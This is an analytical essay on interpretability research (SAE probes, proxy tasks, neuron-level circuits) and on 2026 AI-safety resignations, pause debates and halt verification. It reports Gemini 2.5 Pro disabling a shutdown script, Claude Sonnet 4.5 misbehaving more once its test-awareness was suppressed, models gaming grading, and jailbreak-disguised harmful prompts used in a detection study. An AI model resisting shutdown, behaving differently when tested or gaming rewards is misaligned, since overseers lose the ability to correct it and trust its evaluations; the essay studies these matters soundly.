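Suppose an SAE has learned the three patterns in the table and λ is 0.1. It can describe Hebrew text with the Hebrew feature alone, at strength 1, which copies (1, 0) exactly with a penalty of 0.1. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 for the three features would also copy it exactly, but with a penalty of 0.4, so training favours the simpler description. However, the penalty also makes the copy slightly wrong, because a strength of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, slightly below 0.1. Some later SAEs, including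 DeepMind's, penalise the number of active features instead. That removes this bias, but their copies still contain errors.

The loss does not measure whether a person can understand the features or whether the network uses them, so researchers had to check that afterwards. The first checks were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater, who did not know which were which, found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

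### The tests behind the retreat

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

The team therefore looked for a task that people would care about even if they had never heard of SAEs. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

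The team used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for the main test. To make the test hard, the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. It also placed some harmful text in innocuous requests, such as asking only how many words it contained. Some of the jailbreaks and disguises appeared only in the final test.

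The researchers expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use every activation, including any that match the training labels by chance. The researchers thought a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to rely on chance matches.

The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 999 times in 1,000. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

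Another measurement suggested part of the reason. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, evidently because the SAE had lost information that the probe needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped the team clean up the data. One SAE feature seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples included questions. They fixed this before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless.

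Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered many more tasks, using 113 datasets that each had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they used some of the examples to choose the best of five standard methods, then measured its accuracy on the rest. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the test. This time they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

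SAE probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some of the labels were wrong. They also did worse on eight datasets in which the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

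An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result by letting the SAE probes use every token in a prompt instead of only the last, which raised the probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the competing methods could also use every token effectively.

These are good tests of whether SAEs help with classification but weaker tests of whether SAEs find a network's real concepts. As Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out, even the true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had missed the concept of harmful intent or the network had no such simple concept. The two studies were also not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

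The DeepMind team said its own result would not have been enough to change course. Other groups' failures to beat simpler methods when they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to steer models or remove knowledge from them also influenced the decision. At this point the team's judgment covered only SAEs. It made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It also warned that fundamental flaws are very hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

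### The pragmatic vision

The December 2025 announcement went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal. Google DeepMind listed several obstacles:

- Superposition, especially when a network spreads a concept across several layers.
- Modern AI agents write long chains of reasoning, use tools and choose words partly at random, so there is much more computation to explain.
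- SAEs and similar tools still make significant errors. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had left out as error, with no sign that this will end.
- Self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment does not show what the first part was doing.
- Researchers can train networks that are easier to understand, but the methods are too expensive for the most capable models.

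None of these proves that the goal is impossible, and the team wrote that it "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment". It answered the question "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". It did not want everyone to stop, but argued that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, because complete understanding seemed far off and useful work did not require it. The team wanted results within about ten years and gave extra weight to the next two to five, in case very capable AI arrived soon. Its verdict therefore combined two senses of "intractable", that no known method works and that success may come too late.

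The team proposed organising research around proxy tasks instead of the old goal. These are measurable tasks whose success is taken as evidence of progress on a goal that nobody can test yet. Researchers can't study the dangerous AI systems of the future, for example, but they can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it. The team considered a proxy task good if success would convince researchers that they were closer to the larger goal. It warned that people can optimise for a proxy until success no longer indicates progress. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

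The team also advised trying the simplest method first. Its example was a study of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was treating the maths as more important than the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

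The example the team emphasised most came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's standard tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group found a pattern of activation associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

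### Proxy tasks as a reason to stop

DeepMind's team set a short time limit for individual projects, whereas Lakatos never set one for abandoning a programme. A researcher may follow curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then has to find a proxy task that confirms the insight. Researchers who can't find one may extend the period once, and should move on if they still can't.

The team did not apply such a rule to reverse-engineering as a whole, and it would have been hard to write one. Failure on a proxy task can show that a tool is not worth the effort, but the goal may still be reachable with another tool. The 2025 tests were about SAEs, while the team dropped the larger goal because it judged more broadly that several years of work, by the team and others, had produced disappointing progress.

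Critics also objected that proxy tasks reward researchers for changing a model's behaviour rather than understanding it. Working inside a network is slow and expensive. If each project has to beat cheaper methods on a chosen measure, the surviving projects will be those that scored well on it, whether or not anyone learned how the network works. A commenter on the announcement added that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

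DeepMind answered that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model behaves as it does, they can predict the effect of a small change to the prompt, then make the change and check. This answer works well for particular behaviours but less well for research that might take years to produce any prediction, and the team admitted that its members disagreed about how much of that research to do.

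DeepMind's favourite example also partly supports the critics. According to the announcement, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful for finding one. DeepMind's team thought Lindsey's group could work this way because it had excellent research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

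### Leo Gao's reply

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving a personal opinion. Gao compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can take many experiments and leave a misleading picture. Gao likened full understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thought full understanding would be more likely to carry over to future systems, because someone who fixes software by changing settings at random does not know when the fix will stop working.

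Gao cited the shrinking size of circuits, the sets of parts that together produce a behaviour, as evidence of progress. A well-known 2022 paper explained one simple behaviour of a language model with more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and the paper did not explain the neurons. By late 2025, Gao's group could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the whole circuit in a day.

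Gao acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. The 2022 researchers explained an existing model, whereas Gao's group trained new models to have few connections. Scaling those models up to match the most capable systems would be too expensive, an obstacle DeepMind had already listed. Gao hoped to start with a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and apply the lessons to GPT-2.

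Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the ones its written explanation predicts, or disable everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao concluded that easier versions leave plenty of room to measure improvement, though a sceptic could take the zero scores as a sign that the goal is far away. Gao conceded that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thought the potential benefits made it worth attempting.

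In the comments, one reader questioned whether "full understanding" means anything attainable. If it means that a person can answer any question about the system, the reader argued, it is impossible because the system contains more detail than a person can hold. More time per question would not help, since a certain answer would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. If a well-supported answer is enough, self-repair still makes finding one difficult, and the reader no longer saw how the project differed from the pragmatic one.

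Another reader defended the ambitious goal, arguing that many pragmatic methods find a warning signal inside a model and then train or select models that don't show it, which can produce models that hide the signal. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause instead. This reader considered an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and a lot of work by AI systems, even if its results looked limited now.

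The first reader is right that nobody has defined full understanding well enough to say when a team has achieved it, which also makes it hard to declare the goal impossible. But a partial account could be much more complete than anything available in 2025, and the second reader's argument requires only that.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that month, proposed automating the work. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and the assistant would have to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This avoids the limits of human memory. However, users might then see only the assistant's answers, without sharing its complete understanding of the model.

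### The return of the neuron

Research in 2026 called into question the belief that had led people to SAEs in the first place, that individual neurons are hopelessly tangled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They kept a small set of neurons working normally, replaced the activations of the others with their averages, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

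faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (whole model − nothing)

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's score gap between the right and wrong verbs that a circuit reproduces, measured from a baseline in which every neuron is set to its average. If the gap is 4 points in the full model, 3.6 in the circuit and 0 in the baseline, the faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better.

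Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they compared SAE features with a layer's outputs, in which the neurons' activations have already been mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

Researchers traced how a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. But they conceded that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

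In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The audits counted positive and negative activations separately. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

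Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer network designs. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single concept. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it.

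Cammarata deserves credit for an essay that overturns the author's own work, though Goodfire's business benefits if networks are readable. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave firmer numbers, using a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those sub-networks increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

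All of the paper's figures for how few activations matter came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 other models or variants, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons needed rose, and was about 20 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

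Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supported Cammarata on the central point. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the Gospels. Its output explains the pairing, since it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

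### Which verdict the neurons weaken

The neuron findings weaken the case for SAEs. If a network's own neurons are about as easy to use, researchers have less reason to train a second network that imperfectly reconstructs the first one's activations. DeepMind's judgment against SAEs therefore looks better supported than it did in 2025.

DeepMind's verdict on full reverse-engineering looks weaker, because the first obstacle it listed was superposition. The main reason for thinking neurons unreadable was that many of them respond to unrelated things, and much of that now seems to have been an effect of poor tools. Researchers who work directly with neurons also avoid the copying errors that DeepMind complained about. The new results don't disprove superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the hypothesis from the observation that neurons respond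 to unrelated things, and a network could still store extra concepts as patterns across neurons that each look interpretable.

The other obstacles remain. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so removing one part still reveals little about what that part does. Most of the 2026 experiments explain a short piece of text or a single prediction, such as a verb or a capital city. Nobody has explained an agent's work over several hours in this way. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalled that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate dangerous behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description of what a neuron does in ordinary text may not hold in the unusual situations where that behaviour would appear.

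Neurons have also had a mixed result on a task like the one SAEs failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, the neurons needed no labels or extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. By DeepMind's standard of usefulness on real tasks, neurons have made a better start than SAEs did.

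In 2025 the main argument against complete reverse-engineering was that nobody had a reliable way to divide a network into readable parts. If Cammarata is even roughly right, the main difficulty is now how many parts there are and how they interact. AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, so the work may come to take much less effort. But people could still end up with millions of accurate descriptions without being able to predict what the whole network will do.

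## Leaving technical safety work to campaign for a halt

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its main goal but continued doing technical research. Other people in AI have gone further and concluded that technical safety work won't be enough, and that companies or governments need to stop, or at least slow, the development of more powerful systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that it might one day have to reach the same conclusion.

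### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy, sets out three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe:

- Optimistic. Existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- Intermediate. A catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
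- Pessimistic. Safety is essentially unsolvable, because people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are. Nobody should build one.

Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, and thought mechanistic interpretability looked most promising at the harder end of these. In a pessimistic scenario, it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

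Anthropic stated in advance what it would do if alignment proved unsolvable, but not what result would convince it that this was the case. Because the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", it would assume that it could be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It also planned to commit to not developing models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

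The software designer Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, objecting in notes on it that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. That criticism is stronger now. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *AI #195* that Anthropic was selling shares to the public that week, which gives many more people a financial interest in the company not warning of danger.

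### Whether the evidence could arrive in time

No one has proved that alignment is impossible, and Anthropic expected to learn whether it is mainly from experiments. If its safety techniques kept failing, that would be a key sign that alignment was impossible, and better ways of measuring safety would let the company convince others of this.

The failure of safety techniques would not by itself show that the problem is impossible, because they would also fail in an intermediate scenario where the solution was five years away. A second difficulty, which Anthropic itself pointed out, is that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone built a very powerful system.

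An invented example shows how little a clean test might reveal. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimistic scenario is true. Today's models would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time in the easier scenarios and 80% of the time in the pessimistic one, because they are not yet capable enough for the worst problems to appear. If a model passes, the chance of the pessimistic scenario becomes

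(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If the model fails, the chance rises to about 33%. Neither result would justify dismissing the possibility that alignment is unsolvable, or calling for a worldwide halt on the grounds that it is.

Tests have also become harder to interpret since 2023 because models can recognise them. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic until September 2026, told Axios that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anthropic had already shown that a perfect score can be misleading, in an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

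Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies' safety plans might work. But according to a summary of his 2026 interview by Reed, all the evidence for them comes from models that are still subhuman in important respects. Conclusive evidence would have to come from stronger systems, and by then it might be too late to stop them.

A company that waits for proof that alignment is unsolvable will probably never warn people in time. Under the stricter default in Anthropic's essay, the company must show that it is *not* in a pessimistic scenario. By that standard, Anthropic had grounds for serious concern by September 2026, when the head of its alignment science work said publicly that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

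### The departures and warnings of 2026

That admission was a reply to Coxon, who had resigned the day before. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, rather than on safety research. He did this first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself.

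He objected to haste but did not call alignment unsolvable. "Attempting to speedrun alignment", he wrote, should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. He was optimistic about coordination and thought recent security incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. In his view, a global race might require a measure with greater downsides, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

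Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence of where he thought the race was leading than of what Anthropic had done so far.

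Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people in the company believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He stayed in his job and thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

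Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also stayed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". That weekend Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier so that safety work could catch up. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), summarises his proposals as access for independent evaluators, coordination between the leading companies and governments, and eventually international cooperation. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models on the same terms as its own staff. These steps go some way towards sounding the alarm but fall well short of the halt Anthropic had described for a near-pessimistic scenario.

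Josh Engels, who co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026) reported his fear of "immense harm" within five years. At METR he planned to study the causes of misalignment, whether existing safeguards are good enough, and whether the industry can solve the problem at all. He wanted more time, and nobody yet knew how to keep AI safe while it was improving itself. Safety researcher Joe Benton also joined METR. Neither man gave up technical work by moving there, and Engels was going to look for the kind of evidence that Anthropic's plan had called for.

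Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Bilal Chughtai left DeepMind too, warning that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's products, quit because the company's "culture is broken", according to Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*. His complaint differs from Chughtai's because a better-run company could in principle fix its culture, however hard alignment is.

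Irving's position has changed more visibly. In 2024 he told TIME that alignment was a solvable problem on which researchers were making slow progress. He then served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gave about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone and called for an immediate pause in development. He did not claim the number was precise, and said it reflected several basic disagreements about AI that he expected to remain open until it was too late to change course. He has not left technical work, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

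Paul Christiano had criticised MIRI for being too sure that alignment is hard, but in November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is a criticism of current methods on a short timetable, so it is compatible with his earlier view that people could solve the problem with more effort.

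On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their doubts are worth taking seriously because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. However, Axios did not report how many held each view or which tests persuaded them.

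None of the named people claims that alignment is unsolvable. Except for Robinson, they mainly say that a solution will not come in time. Even MIRI's forecast is conditional. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods.

### Solvable or hard

Some alignment researchers are more hopeful. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was neglecting safety, and then joined Anthropic. In January 2026 he argued that alignment increasingly looks solvable, though it is not solved, noting that automated audits were finding less misbehaviour in newer models. He also thinks people only need to align an AI good enough to take over alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves.

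Hubinger had defended a gloomier view in his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He agreed that most current models were fairly well aligned, but thought they had not yet posed the difficult problems. One is supervising a system whose work the supervisors cannot judge. Another is that training an AI on long real-world tasks may reward it for acquiring power and resources, which are useful for almost any task.

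Leike and his colleague Hubinger disagree less about today's models than about what they imply for future ones. Leike's audits are good evidence that ordinary misbehaviour has become rarer, though the trend is less certain because models can recognise tests. His argument about automated research would matter more if it held, because it offers a way to finish the work quickly. But it depends on people being able to tell whether an AI's alignment research is sound, which is a version of the supervision problem that worries Hubinger.

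The length of training tasks is another point of dispute. Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, has argued that companies train models mostly on tasks that last a week, or at most a month, and that models will not learn to attempt to take over the world because this is too short for a takeover to pay off. Asked about this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving called it "a completely wrong argument".

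### Should worried employees quit?

In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander argued against the idea that people who fear AI are obliged to stop working on it. He coined "SURA" as an abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines its supporters as believing that worried companies should stop even if their competitors continue, that worried employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others do not.

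Alexander prefers Plan A, a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which researchers could work on alignment. Plan C, which he calls dangerous, is for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the others allowed, so a two-month lead would give them two months. They would use the time to study alignment with the help of AI just short of superintelligence, then release a system they hoped was safe just before their rivals caught up. Alexander argues that advocates of SURA damage Plan C while doing little or nothing to make Plan A more likely.

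A simple formula separates the disagreements. If *a* is the chance of a global pause, *s₁* the chance of a good outcome with one, and *s₂* the chance without one, the overall chance of a good outcome is

P = a·s₁ + (1 − a)·s₂

Suppose the chance of a pause (a) is 20%, and the chance of success is 90% with a pause (s₁) and 50% under Plan C without one (s₂). The overall chance of success (P) is then 58%. If a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, P rises by 0.4 points. But if the resignations also weaken the careful companies and lower s₂ by half a point, the gain disappears. Someone who gives Plan C a 10% chance of success would see P rise by 0.8 points from the same increase in a, and would accept about twice as large a fall in s₂.

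These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real effects of a resignation. But the formula shows that people can agree about how hard alignment is and still disagree about quitting. It also shows why the effect of quitting depends on the researcher's job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, a careful company may lose some of its lead, but the whole race may also slow a little. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company loses some of the expertise Plan C depends on, though the researcher may do equally useful work elsewhere, as Engels might at METR.

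In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted what he called Alexander's best point, that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C. But he thought moderate versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C, since a company's staff and rivals also hear the warnings. He argued that public resignations obviously work to raise the alarm, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Coxon's posts, which drew 169 million views in five days, support him on publicity, but it is harder to establish whether publicity brings a pause any closer.

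Irving (2026) gave a more practical reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describing a pause that a single company could try without permanently giving up the race. The company would stop its largest training runs, or all capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, and resume training if nobody else followed. This is a good answer to the charge that SURA's supporters have no plan for a race that continues, because the company would keep its researchers and could return to Plan C after losing a limited amount of time.

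Companies could promise to pause only if their competitors also pause, so that none would have to go first. Irving doubts this would be easier, because each company would have to decide whether its competitors had really stopped, based on ambiguous evidence and guesses about their strategy, and companies don't tend to act on such evidence. His own proposal has a similar weakness. It lets a company resume whenever others fail to follow, so the company will have to judge whether they have followed, with a strong commercial interest in deciding that they have not.

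Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacked Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wrote that it is "functionally" the same as an openly nationalist race for AI. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to arrive before the bad guys. Buterin appealed to a principle from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Racing fails this test because anyone can claim to be the responsible party and race.

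Alexander answered that he had always put mutual agreement first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he ranks a pause that includes every government first and a pause among the careful companies second. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. This is a large concession, because Plan C is just a race if the leaders never pause.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander. He argued that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up, and nobody would have a large enough lead to take expensive precautions. He also saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which is the opposite of Christiano's forecast. If Decker's forecast is right, there is much less reason to rush a campaign. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he described his views as independent.

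Some participants wanted to divide effort between aligning AI and slowing it down instead of choosing one. Herd and cousin_it disagreed more at first, but came to agree on many points after exchanging drafts privately (*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, 2026). Engels and Irving are already combining the two.

A halt could hinder alignment research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. If so, a halt would leave researchers studying weaker systems than the ones they need to make safe. This is a reason to want a long halt, or one that permits some closely supervised experiments. It is not a good reason to continue at full speed, because researchers still had much to learn from the models of 2026. In *Live disagreements with people around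 me* (2026), Katja Grace thinks that the risk of never restarting is low and that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much.

### How inspectors could verify a halt

Campaigners for a halt face a tractability problem too. No government is likely to stop if it suspects a rival is continuing in secret, so a treaty would need some way to detect cheating.

The most promising way to verify a halt is to track computing power. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They could visit the building, compare serial numbers with the register, and check that the electricity supply and cooling match the declared equipment. Satellite images and records of electricity use could help find undeclared sites.

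Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. A country might want to keep its data centres so that people could go on using existing AI, and inspectors would have to distinguish this from training a new system. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
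2. The operator gives inspectors a record of the training that is supposed to have produced the snapshots.
3. The inspectors pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training, to see whether the snapshots match.

Suppose a country has 100,000 declared chips and uses 1% of them for forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, and each check is reliable, the chance that they examine at least one of the guilty chips is

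1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

These odds are much better than those of a biological weapons inspector, to whom a factory making weapons and a legitimate one look alike. But they apply only to declared chips.

Whistleblowers are the main safeguard against a secret site. A large training project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might report it if the treaty offered them protection and a safe place to live. They could also report things that no instrument can detect, such as research on paper. Inspectors could then visit at short notice. It is uncertain how well this would work in a country that punishes dissent, and the Soviet biological weapons programme employed many people for years before anyone exposed it.

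### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, a ban on training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring of training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 20 times the limit.

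Members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip of 2023, into monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would therefore take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the limit. The threshold is low enough that a hobbyist's machine is no great danger, but it covers a very large number of ordinary business computers.

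The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Members would rely on intelligence gathering, inspections on demand and protection for whistleblowers, and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused to stop. MIRI judged the system technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it and acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

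### The technical gaps

Undeclared chips are the most immediate weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach MIRI's limit in about three days. They would need roughly 14 megawatts of power, no more than many factories use. A register started today would have to account for years of past sales, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every chip.

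Training has also become harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In much modern training, a model produces many attempted solutions, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks much like answering customers' questions.

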